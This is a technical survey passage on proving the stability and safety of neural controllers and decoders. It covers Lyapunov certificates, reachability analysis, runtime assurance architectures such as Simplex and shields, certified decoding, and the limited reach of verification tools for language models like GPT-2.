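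Splitting the region into smaller boxes does not help, because V(f(x)) − V(x) is zero at the equilibrium, so no tool can prove that it is negative throughout a box containing that point. Rounding also causes problems near the equilibrium, since at x = 10⁻⁶ an error-free loop lowers V by less than 10⁻¹².

Most tools therefore leave a small hole around the equilibrium unchecked. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a hole of radius 10⁻⁶ and gives radii from about 10⁻⁴ to 0.1 for three competing methods. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that a proof with a hole can at best establish practical stability, which is convergence to a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and not asymptotic stability, which includes convergence to the equilibrium itself.

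An argument about slopes near the target can fill this gap in the proof. Suppose that |e(x)| ≤ cx² near the target for some constant c. This is less than 0.5|x| whenever |x| is below 1/(2c), so the loop converges from anywhere in that range. If the proof for the outer region shows that the deviation falls close to 2ε, and 2ε is below 1/(2c), the two proofs together show convergence to exactly zero.

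Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, apply the same idea to systems with three states. They approximate the loop near the equilibrium with a linear one and bound the difference using second derivatives. For a magnetic levitation system, they left out a ball of radius 0.04 around the equilibrium, and the local argument covered any radius up to 0.062. However, they used the largest second derivatives found at densely sampled points instead of a proven bound, so this step is not strictly a proof. If the true maximum values were about 55% higher, the argument would no longer cover the ball.

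### Learning from counterexamples

No general recipe produces a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear system, so researchers often train a network to be one. They sample states and penalise each violation, for example by max(0, V(f(x)) − V(x) + δ), where δ is a small margin. A penalty of zero means only that the condition holds at the sampled states, so a verifier then searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, the researchers add that state to the training data and retrain the networks, repeating until the verifier proves that no violation exists. Bad training can keep this process from finishing, but it cannot produce a false certificate if the verifier is sound.

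Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao introduced this method for neural controllers in 2019, training the controller and the Lyapunov function together. Hu and colleagues use the same kind of verifier, a program called dReal. It applies interval bounds and branch-and-bound to boxes of states, and stops splitting them when they reach a minimum size.

Later groups replaced slow parts of the process. In 2021, Hongkai Dai and co-authors used mixed-integer programming, which encodes each ReLU unit's on or off state as a binary variable. In 2023, Junlin Wu and co-authors found most counterexamples by following gradients, which is much faster than calling the verifier. In 2024, Lujie Yang and co-authors used only these faster searches during training, then did the proof using bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. They required V to decrease only inside the region they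 intended to certify. They also proved stability for controllers that estimate the state from partial measurements, a setting where Doyle had shown that linear theory offers no general margin.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on certifying larger regions and making the proof easier. Haoyu Li and co-authors trained with an equation that describes the full region of attraction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli choose a form for V that guarantees positivity, so the verifier only has to prove the decrease condition. Their best version is V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where G is a network that limits how much distances can shrink or stretch. With factors of 0.5 and 2, V must lie between 0.125|x|² and 2|x|².

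The experiments used an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two states. The controllers had 177 parameters and the Lyapunov networks had 321 to 342. For the pendulum, the structured network passed its first check in all five runs, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 checks on average. Total time was about the same for both, at a little over four minutes. The average certified region covered 23% of the checked box with the structured network and 7% with the ordinary one. Enlarging the box without retraining increased the structured network's average region about sixfold.

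For the vehicle, a plain quadratic function did better than any of the networks. After enlargement, its average certified region was 2.3 times as large as the structured network's, and the whole process took 73 seconds instead of 156. Both test problems are small, and the pendulum is also easier to control because its motor can exert about eight times the maximum torque from gravity.

Detailleur and colleagues use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to find V without a cycle of training and checking. They describe a ReLU unit with input z and output y exactly by the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The solver searches for a V that makes certain expressions equal to sums of squares, which can never be negative, so a solution is also a certificate. The method requires the machine's dynamics to be polynomial. They also note that deciding stability is NP-hard even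 for a network with a single neuron.

### Proofs one linear region at a time

Hyperlyve, the tool that Yarbrough and colleagues built, uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within one region, ∇V is a constant vector g, so the decrease condition becomes g · f(x) < 0, where only the dynamics f are still nonlinear. Positivity is easier to check because a linear function on such a region takes its lowest value at a corner.

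The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, is the smallest example. It has two regions, with gradients 1 and −1. For a system with dx/dt = −x + x³, the conditions are −x + x³ < 0 for positive x and x − x³ < 0 for negative x. Both hold when |x| < 1.

The program finds the regions by starting in one and crossing its sides into the neighbours. Each layer of the network divides the previous layer's regions further, so separate processor cores can work on separate regions. For an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, Hyperlyve found all 39,835 regions in 8 seconds, while two other tools took 350 and 1,212 seconds. The paper's claim of a more than 150-fold speedup matches only the comparison with the slower tool on this network. On the three networks with the fewest regions, one of the other tools was faster than Hyperlyve.

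Yarbrough and colleagues then used Hyperlyve to train and prove Lyapunov functions. The table also shows how long α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, took to check functions of the same size without dividing them into regions first:

| System | States | Neural controller | Lyapunov network | Training and proof | Final check, Hyperlyve | Final check, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
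| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 | 2 layers of 8 | 11 s | 6.5 s | 14.7 s |
| Lorenz equations | 3 | none | 2 layers of 24 | 43 s | 11.7 s | 32.7 s |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | 4 layers of 64 | 3 layers of 14 | 53 min | 143 s | over 1 hour |
| Epidemic model | 10 | none | 3 layers of 8 | 77 s | about 3 s | over 1 hour |

The two neural controllers were already trained, and Hyperlyve learned only the Lyapunov functions. The ten-state result is for a model without a controller, so the largest neural-controlled system here has four states. The region checked for the robot arm extends up to 22.5 degrees from equilibrium at each joint.

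Hyperlyve also finds violations that other tools miss or take much longer to find. One nearly finished candidate for the robot arm violated the conditions in a single region. Hyperlyve found the violation in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, did not find it within an hour.

Yarbrough and colleagues treat the entire checked box as certified and count this as an advantage over methods that certify a region of attraction. The check alone does not justify this for every system. One of their test systems, with no controller, is

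dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂

The function was checked only on a box where both states lie between −10 and 10. Solving the equations shows that a trajectory from the corner (10, 10) leaves this box, and x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before it returns. The system is stable from every starting point, but a check limited to the box cannot prove stability from (10, 10).

They also argue that checking such a Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule violations out quickly. For the decrease condition, they reduce a known hard problem, deciding whether a quadratic function is negative throughout a flat-sided region, to a check on one linear region. The difficulty can therefore come from the machine's dynamics even when the network is simple.

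The decrease condition also causes a problem for general verifiers because it applies V to both the current state and the next one. The verification competition's original specification language could not express a property that uses the same network twice, so a benchmark designer had to merge the whole loop into a single network file. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version of the language, released in 2026, supports repeated networks and nonlinear operations.

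### Following the reachable set

Reachability tools follow a set of states forward in time and need no Lyapunov function. Their main difficulty is that small overestimates can grow. For example, if a machine has next state x′ = x + u and the controller is u = −0.5x, the deviation x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that adds these intervals gets −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58 and the true range is about ±0.001. To avoid this, the tool has to track how u depends on x, for example with linear bounds.

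The ARCH competition, which compares tools for verifying systems with continuous motion, has had a category for neural controllers since 2019. One standard problem is an adaptive cruise control with six state variables, controlled by a network with five layers of 20 units. The car in front brakes, and a tool must prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The initial speed of each car varies by only 0.2 metres per second. Another problem is a quadrotor with twelve state variables. Halving the range of each would create 4,096 starting boxes, so tools cannot rely on splitting alone.

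Such a proof normally covers a limited time. It extends to all future times if the tool can show that the machine returns to an already checked set of states and can only repeat the same behaviour from there.

Aircraft collision avoidance shows why verification should cover the whole control loop. The usual ACAS Xu properties each concern a single turn advisory, so proving them does not rule out a collision after a sequence of advisories. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whether the sequence prevents collisions by working backwards from collision states to find encounters that could lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, ideal manoeuvres, immediate compliance and an intruder flying in a straight line, they found encounters in which aircraft following the original networks' advisories collide.

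### Dependence on a model of the machine

All of these proofs use f, the equations of the closed loop, which may be approximate even before anyone trains a network. For example, Ledesma Martin and Pauli replace continuous motion with steps of 0.05 seconds and assume that the rate of change is constant during each step, so their certificates apply to this simplified model.

A proof can allow for errors in the model by including a disturbance w, so that the next state is f(x) + w. For the one-state loop with |w| ≤ ε, the earlier calculation again gives convergence to within 2ε. A gust of wind can exceed any such limit, so the assumption that |w| ≤ ε can fail with some probability. Suppose the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, and the proof allows for six standard deviations. Each disturbance exceeds this limit with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹. A controller that acts 20 times a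 second takes 72,000 steps an hour, so the probability of at least one such failure in an hour is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

Hu and colleagues estimate the equations from data. They assume that the dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions, such as x₁ and x₁x₃, with unknown weights. With exact measurements and enough varied samples, a linear calculation recovers the weights. If the measured rates of change contain noise, a whole set of models fits the data, and the Lyapunov function has to work for all of them. Their sufficient condition for the decrease is

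2∇V · f̂ + α|Δᵀ∇V|² + |z|²/α < 0

Here f̂ is the estimated dynamics, Δ is a matrix that bounds the noise, z describes how the noise affects the estimate at the current state, and α is any positive number. The last two terms bound the harm the noise can do, because 2ab is never more than αa² + b²/α. Training sets α along with the network weights.

One of their examples is the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-state model, with a control input added. They used 300 noise-free samples and six known functions, and gave the controller and the Lyapunov function one hidden layer of 80 units each. dReal proved the conditions for states between −1 and 1, outside a ball of radius 0.1. The uncontrolled motion ranges over tens of units, so the proof covers only states already close to the target. The guarantee also depends on the list of known functions. If the real machine has a friction term missing from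 the list, collecting more data will not add it to the model.

Camera inputs make the model much harder to write down, since no equation gives the image a camera will record from each position. An engineer could assume that the vision network estimates x with an error of at most ε. In the one-state loop, the action becomes −1.5 times the estimate, and the deviation converges to within 3ε of zero. But tests on images can support the limit ε only statistically, and only for lighting, weather and scenery similar to those in the test images.

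Sydney Katz and co-authors took another approach in 2022 for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position and joined it to the controller. The combined network has only a few inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues listed all 280,217 linear regions of a network from that study in 78 seconds. Proofs about the combined network cover only the images the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

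A controller needs a model of the machine even for a worst-case guarantee, but a decoder doesn't need a channel model for one. The minimum-distance theorem holds for any noise that flips at most t bits, so engineers need a channel model only to calculate how often more than t bits flip. They can also measure the channel before they choose a decoder, because the decoder does not affect the noise. A new controller, however, may take the machine into states that the earlier data never covered, where the equations fitted to that data may be wrong.

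Feedback gives a controller one advantage over a decoder, because the controller measures the result of each disturbance and can respond. When four flips cause a decoder that corrects three to output the wrong codeword, later blocks cannot repair the error. If a gust exceeds the controller's assumed limit but leaves the machine inside its region of attraction, the proof applies again from the new state. In the one-state loop without network error, a single disturbance of 1 shrinks to less than 0.001 within ten steps.

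## Checking the output and falling back on a proven component

A system can have a proven guarantee even when nobody can prove anything about its learned component. The engineer adds a simple test that checks every output and a proven component that takes over when an output fails. The proof then only has to cover the test and the fallback.

Checking a network's output and falling back on a classical decoder can restore the guarantee that training does not provide. Suppose a neural decoder for the BCH (63,45) code proposes a codeword, and the receiver counts the positions where it differs from the received word. If there are at most three, no other codeword is that close, so the receiver accepts the proposal. Otherwise it runs a bounded-distance decoder and uses the network's answer only if that decoder reports a failure. The combination corrects every pattern of up to three bit flips, however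 bad the network is. A good network also corrects some patterns of four or more flips, but without a guarantee.

The method works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Confirming that a word belongs to this code takes only 18 parity checks, even though the code has 3.5 × 10¹³ codewords. The proof covers the quality of accepted outputs but not how often the test accepts one. If the network were useless, the test would reject nearly all of its outputs, and the receiver would almost always fall back on its old decoder after an extra delay.

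### Parity checks and checksums

The share of wrong outputs that pass the code's parity checks varies widely between codes. When Hwang and colleagues tested a neural decoder at a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 decibels, parity checks detected every observed error on one 128-bit code and none on the BCH (63,51) code.

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) catches most wrong codewords. Before encoding, the sender treats the message bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides that polynomial by a fixed one of degree r, and appends the r-bit remainder. The receiver repeats the division after decoding and compares the remainders. An error goes undetected only if the fixed polynomial divides the error pattern. This cannot happen when all the wrong bits lie within r consecutive positions, because the pattern is then a power of x times a polynomial of degree below r.

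Engineers usually estimate that a fraction 2⁻ʳ of other errors pass the check, which is about 1 in 17 million for 24 check bits. If a decoder outputs a wrong message once in a thousand blocks, about 6 blocks in 10¹¹ then contain an undetected error. The estimate assumes that wrong messages are spread evenly over the possible remainders, but a trained decoder might favour patterns that the check misses. A message authentication code avoids this assumption by computing the check bits with fresh random numbers available only to the sender and the checking program. With a suitable formula, a wrong message passes with probability at most 2⁻ʳ, whatever the decoder does.

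### Proving that a codeword is the most likely one

A parity check or CRC cannot show that the decoder has found the most likely codeword, but some classical decoders can prove this. Linear-programming decoding, which Jon Feldman and co-authors published in 2005, replaces the set of codewords with a larger region that contains them all and is easier to search. If the best point in the region is a codeword, no other codeword can be better. GRAND, a 2019 method, guesses noise patterns from most to least likely, so the first codeword it finds is the most likely one. Both proofs depend on how the decoder searches, and a neural network does not search in either way.

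Hwang and colleagues therefore use two tests that work for a candidate from any source. An error pattern is valid if flipping its bits makes all the parity checks pass. The reliability of a received bit is the absolute value of its log-likelihood ratio, and the most likely codeword corresponds to the valid pattern whose bits have the lowest total reliability.

A diffusion network guides the search for candidates. The search starts with every bit undecided, then repeatedly picks the bit the network predicts most confidently and tries both values, building a tree of partial patterns. The program drops branches whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the best branch's, such as one thousandth, and keeps at most 256. When a parity check has only one undecided bit left, the check determines that bit. At every step, the program also completes each partial pattern in two ways, once with no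 further flips and once with the network's most likely values. It keeps the lowest-weight valid pattern it has found and applies both tests to it.

The dual bound uses the failed parity checks. A valid pattern must flip at least one bit in each of them, since otherwise the check would still fail. The program assigns each failed check a nonnegative weight, such that the weights of the failed checks containing any one bit sum to at most that bit's reliability. For every valid pattern, the total reliability of the bits it flips is therefore at least the sum of all the weights, and a candidate whose total is no more than this sum is optimal.

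The distance test uses the minimum distance d. A candidate that flips f bits passes if f is less than d and its cost is at most the sum of the d − f smallest reliabilities among the bits it does not flip. If it passes, no other valid pattern costs less. Any other valid pattern differs from the candidate by a codeword with at least d ones. At most f of these are at positions the candidate flips, so the other pattern flips at least d − f bits that the candidate does not. Switching to it saves at most the candidate's whole cost and adds at least the sum in the test.

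This is the first of the paper's two main theorems. The second is that if a block passes either test, its output is the most likely codeword, so no further search could improve it. Neither proof requires any assumptions about the network.

For example, suppose a sender using the (7,4) Hamming code, with d = 3, transmits 0110011 and the receiver gets 0110001, with a reliability of 0.4 for bit 6 and 2 for each of the other six bits. The syndrome points to bit 6, so the candidate is the codeword obtained by flipping that bit. It passes the distance test because the two smallest reliabilities among the other bits add up to 4, which is more than 0.4. It also passes the dual bound because both failed checks contain bit 6, so their dual values can add up to 0.4, the reliability of the flipped bit.

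The most likely codeword is not always the one that was sent. Suppose the noise flips bits 5 and 6 of the same codeword, and the reliabilities are unchanged. The syndrome points to bit 3, which has a reliability of 2, while the reliabilities of the two bits actually flipped add up to 2.4. Because 2 is less than 0.4 + 2, the distance test certifies the wrong codeword. Adding up the probabilities of all 16 codewords shows that the certified one had only a 46% chance of being the one sent, compared with 90% in the first example.

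A certified output can be wrong only when a maximum-likelihood decoder would also be wrong, so a proven bound on that decoder's failure probability also bounds the probability of a wrong certified output. For the BCH (63,45) code with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, a bounded-distance decoder fails with probability 6 × 10⁻¹³, and a maximum-likelihood decoder fails no more often. If the receiver passes every uncertified block to the bounded-distance decoder, the union bound limits the failure probability of the whole system to 1.2 × 10⁻¹², even though the network inside it is unproved.

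### How often the certificates apply

Hwang and colleagues tested 15 codes with 31 to 128 bits at five signal strengths. The table gives the percentage of blocks they certified for five of the codes, with the block length and number of message bits in brackets:

| Code | 2 dB | 4 dB | 6 dB | More successful test at 4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCH (63,36) | 31.4 | 88.8 | 99.9 | distance |
| BCH (63,45) | 24.7 | 83.7 | 99.8 | distance |
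| LDPC (49,24) | 31.4 | 81.3 | 99.4 | distance |
| LDPC (121,80) | 8.9 | 72.4 | 99.5 | dual bound |
| Polar (128,64) | 0.3 | 18.7 | 85.2 | dual bound |

The dual bound works best when each parity check covers few bits, and the distance test works best when the code has a large, proven minimum distance d. Five of the codes had no such proof, and an overestimate of d could produce false certificates, so the group turned off the distance test for them. Under heavy noise, the candidate often flips d or more bits, and then the distance test cannot apply.

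On nine codes at 4 decibels, 96.7% to 100% of the block errors were in uncertified blocks. The 4.1 million certified blocks contained 46 errors, or about one in 90,000. Parity checks alone would have exposed many of the errors in uncertified blocks. In the five codes with at least 100 errors that passed the parity checks, 96.7% to 100% of those errors were in uncertified blocks. Flagging the same number of blocks by highest cost would have caught 88.5% to 100% of them. The certificate also provides a proof, but it is only a slightly better warning signal.

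A receiver could ask the sender to repeat every uncertified block. At 4 decibels, the sender would have to repeat 11% of the blocks for the BCH (31,16) code but 81% for the polar code in the table.

The decoder had the lowest bit error rate in 71 of 75 comparisons with four other neural decoders. This accuracy came from the tree search. The certificates saved computation by ending the search early, which reduced the average number of network runs per block from 92 to 29 for the LDPC (121,80) code at 4 decibels. The average still depends heavily on the noise. For the BCH (63,45) code, it was about 1,960 runs at 2 decibels but 0.7 at 6 decibels, where many blocks pass every check on arrival and need no runs.

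In practice, rounding slightly weakens the theorem's guarantee. The program accepts a candidate whose cost exceeds the dual bound by at most 0.0001, so a certified pattern could be very slightly worse than the best one. For the BCH (31,16) code, Hwang and colleagues compared the results with a search through all 65,536 codewords and found no false certificates.

### Neural pre-decoders for quantum codes

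In some quantum decoders, a conventional algorithm handles the errors a neural network leaves instead of checking the network's output. *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for surface codes* (Chamberland, Olle and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolutional network trained to correct small local errors. A matching decoder then processes the remaining triggered checks. Matching runs faster because few triggered checks are left, and the combination is faster overall whenever the time saved in matching exceeds the network's running time.

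The largest gains came at high noise. On the distance-31 surface code with 0.6% physical noise, adding a network with 7.1 million weights reduced the logical error rate to less than a quarter of the rate with matching alone, and reduced decoding time from 91 to 30 microseconds per round of measurements. At distance 21 with 0.3% noise, adding a smaller network raised the logical error rate to about 1.4 times the rate with matching alone. At distance 13 with the same noise, adding any of the three networks with listed times made decoding slower.

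The network can turn a correctable set of errors into an uncorrectable one, so the matching decoder's guarantee does not carry over when the two are combined. Most logical failures that Chamberland and colleagues examined came from leftover strings of errors longer than half the code distance. A minimum-weight decoder completes such a string into a logical error because that takes fewer corrections than undoing it. With a stronger matching decoder that accounts for correlations, all five original networks increased the error rate. A network with 43 million weights helped up to distance 13 but made results slightly worse from distance 17.

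*Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) uses a less intrusive design, in which the local stage only adjusts the starting probabilities of a belief-propagation decoder. This stage makes no corrections itself, but bad starting probabilities could still lead the decoder to a wrong correction.

Counting corrections, as in the BCH example, could restore the worst-case guarantee for matching. The system would accept the combined correction only if the number of errors in it was at most half the code distance, and would otherwise run matching on the original data. At distance 31 the limit is 15 errors, but with 961 data qubits, 31 rounds and 0.6% noise, a block has about 180 errors even if each qubit has only one chance of an error per round. The test would reject almost every block, so the network would save no time.

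### Simplex and the switching condition

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and co-workers developed in the 1990s, applies the same idea to machines. As *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes it, a complex controller normally runs the machine, with a safety controller simple enough to test exhaustively as the backup. A decision module chooses between them.

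The decision module must switch while the backup can still recover, which may be long before the machine reaches an unsafe state. Suppose the machine from the previous section, whose next state is x′ = 2x + u, is limited to actions u between −1 and 1 and breaks if |x| exceeds 5. From x = 1.1, even the strongest correction leads to 1.2, then 1.4, 1.8, 2.6, 4.2 and 7.4. The backup can recover only from states between −1 and 1.

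The decision module should therefore accept an action only if 2x + u lies between −1 and 1. At x = 0.6, an action of 0 would move x to 1.2, so the module rejects it and the backup applies −1, which moves x to 0.2. Accepted actions and backup actions both leave the machine in a recoverable state, so as long as the equation and the measurements are right, the machine can never break, whatever the learned controller outputs.

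For most machines, the recoverable states are harder to write down. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an alternative in which a module simulates, while the machine is running, the path the backup would follow after a proposed action. If that path is safe and ends somewhere the machine can stay safely, the module accepts the action and stores the path. Otherwise the machine follows the last stored path.

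*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that runtime checks can replace verifying the backup controller in advance, so even the backup can be a neural network. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, neural controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

In traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural controller and retrain it after it proposes an unsafe action. The paper's examples were a rover crossing an obstacle field and an artificial pancreas.

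### Shields and safety filters

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, so the controller may try dangerous actions while learning. Mohammed Alshiekh and co-authors introduced shields in 2017 to block such actions. To build a shield, the designer starts with the set of all safe states and repeatedly removes every state from which no action is certain to keep the machine in the set. When there are no more states to remove, those left are the ones from which the machine can stay safe forever. The shield permits only actions that keep the machine in these states. In the example at x = 0.6, it would permit any action between −1 and −0.2.

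A shield can protect the machine during both training and use, but only if the model it relies on is correct. Listing the states also becomes impractical for complex machines, since twelve variables with ten values each give 10¹² states.

A barrier-function filter changes an unsafe action as little as possible instead of replacing it with the backup's action. In the example, it would change the action from 0 to −0.2, which leads to x = 1, the edge of the recoverable set. Any outward disturbance there would make recovery impossible, so a practical filter needs a margin. If disturbances can be as large as 0.1, the recoverable set shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.9.

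Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of a related filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The filter predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a level 180-degree turn, the backup manoeuvre. It computes the smallest safety margin h along that path, including whether the path ends in a state that the backup can keep safe. The command sent to the aircraft is

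(1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a positive constant. Far from the limits, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At h = 0, the backup has full control, so in the mathematical model the aircraft cannot leave the set of recoverable states.

A human flew the aircraft, but the filter's proof would also apply to a neural controller with suitably smooth outputs. In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test, as required, and stayed out of the forbidden airspace in all the position tests. But the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft's response to commands is more complicated than the model's. Near the altitude floor, the filter intervened earlier than necessary, and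 the aircraft bobbed up and down.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. Even if these had been independent random trials, they would show only that the failure probability is below about 19%, with 95% confidence. The theorem gives a much stronger guarantee, but for a model in which the aircraft is a point and there is no wind.

### When checking fails

For many tasks, such as recognising a cat in an image, nobody has a fast and proven way to check the output. An engineer could train a second network to check the first, but the second network would need its own guarantee.

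Where a test exists, it may measure only a proxy for what the user wants. For example, a monitor that tracks only the distance to the car in front will not detect a pedestrian crossing from the side. Training a network to pass the test can make this worse, because the network may learn to pass without solving the task. A decoder trained only to satisfy parity checks could do so by outputting the all-zero codeword every time.

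The fallback can also be too slow. Suppose a quantum computer measures its checks every microsecond, a network needs half a microsecond per round, and the fallback needs 91 microseconds, as matching did at distance 31. If the test rejects 1% of the rounds, the average time per round rises to 1.4 microseconds and unprocessed measurements pile up. The monitor can cause delays too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes Simplex monitors that compute the machine's reachable states within a fixed time budget. If the computation does not finish in time, the monitor has to reject the action to preserve the guarantee.

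A fault in a shared sensor can give both the learned controller and the monitor a wrong reading. In the example, suppose the sensor reports half the true deviation. When x is 0.8, the monitor reads 0.4, predicts that an action of 0 will lead to 0.8, and accepts the action. The true next state is 1.6, from which the backup cannot recover.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a neural flight controller whose safety monitor sends a fault signal when it can no longer provide protection. That signal would not help in the sensor example, because the monitor would be working correctly on wrong data. A human safety pilot also watches the aircraft and can take over at any time, but the pilot is an independent check only when not relying on the same faulty reading.

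## How far the methods reach for large language models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and comes in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. Leading models are now far larger, but most proofs about language models still concern GPT-2 or smaller models.

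### Proofs over sets of texts

GPT-2 can receive about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, run it a number of times proportional to the number of permitted texts, since the model might fail on any text the verifier skips. The paper therefore recommends sets of texts with a structure that a tool can use, such as all texts that match a given pattern, because a small automaton can represent even an infinite set of this kind.

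Most researchers instead vary the embedding, the list of numbers that a language model's first layer substitutes for each token. A tool can use bound propagation to prove that the output stays the same if each of these numbers changes by up to ε.

The difficult part is attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. For each pair of tokens, an attention head multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products to get a score. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. Both lists depend on the input, so the scores contain products of varying quantities, which linear bounds can only approximate.

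Early tools for language dealt with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes two of them, POPQORN and Cert-RNN. Zhouxing Shi and co-authors adapted linear bounds to transformers in 2020. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) instead used zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns and so record which values vary together. More recently, *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) introduced adjustable linear bounds for the products inside attention. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) aims for more precise results through abstraction refinement, which tightens an approximation that is too loose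 to settle whether a property holds.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds by using the fact that attention weights add up to 1. In one example, three weights have the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4, and the property to prove is that the first weight stays the largest. If the tool treats the ranges separately, the first two weights could both be 0.5, so the proof fails. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the property holds.

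They applied the method to two attention heads in the 124-million-weight GPT-2 that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words. For 60 sentences with a repeated name, they tried to prove that the token receiving the most attention stays the same when every embedding value moves by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head and on only one for the other. For the whole model, they proved that the predicted next token stays the same on 20 of 50 texts at the largest perturbation radius they tried.

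These regions are tiny. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A region of that size contains no text except the original, so no user can type any of the other inputs the certificate covers.

The results for several layers are also weaker than proofs. Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound, but in the multi-layer calculations they estimate one error term from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. When they tried a smaller factor, two certificates were false. An extensive search found no counterexample with the chosen factors, which is good evidence but does not prove the estimate of the error term. On a GPT-2 with 355 million weights, the certification rate was 41.1%, though the search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might be certifiable. Each sample took about 45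 minutes.

Larger models also run into a memory limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) write in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations of bound propagation have to keep the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single processor. The smallest GPT-2 represents a text of 1,024 tokens with 786,432 numbers. Bounding each number in a later layer by a linear function of all the input numbers takes 6 × 10¹¹ coefficients, or about 2.5 terabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divide the matrices among several processors, as developers do when they train large models. Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen (2026) presented another approach, ZonoGPT, as a step towards describing sets of values in a way that suits large GPT models.

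Training networks to make their guarantees easier to prove helps with small image networks, and a developer could try the same for language models by limiting the Lipschitz constant. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against this. The limit applies to distances between embeddings rather than differences between texts, and the bounds get looser with every layer. The limit also prevents an attention head from switching sharply from one token to another, which many tasks require. For example, adding "not" to a text can reverse the correct answer, so the output must change a lot in response to a small change in the text.

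### Verified classifiers on top of a language model

A smaller network that takes a language model's embeddings as input is much easier to verify. The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 verification competition contains two such classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical questions that a chatbot might answer with harmful advice. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into numbers, and each classifier takes 30 of them as input and has one hidden layer of 128 units.

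As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the benchmark's designers produced variants of each sentence of the relevant class that kept its meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a second language model rephrase whole sentences. They then took the smallest box containing the embeddings of all the variants. The tool has to prove within 20 seconds that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

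Unlike the GPT-2 regions, these boxes contain embeddings of texts that people might write. However, the proof covers only the classifier that takes Sentence-BERT's embeddings as input. The embedding of a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The box may also contain the embedding of an unrelated sentence, which the classifier would have to give the same label. Testers can estimate how many real paraphrases fall inside the boxes, but only for the kinds of paraphrase they sample.

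### Proofs from a model's internal structure

Bound propagation uses the same procedure for every network. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained networks carry out internally, can show how a particular network solves its task, and that knowledge may make a shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers with one attention layer that receive K numbers and output the largest.

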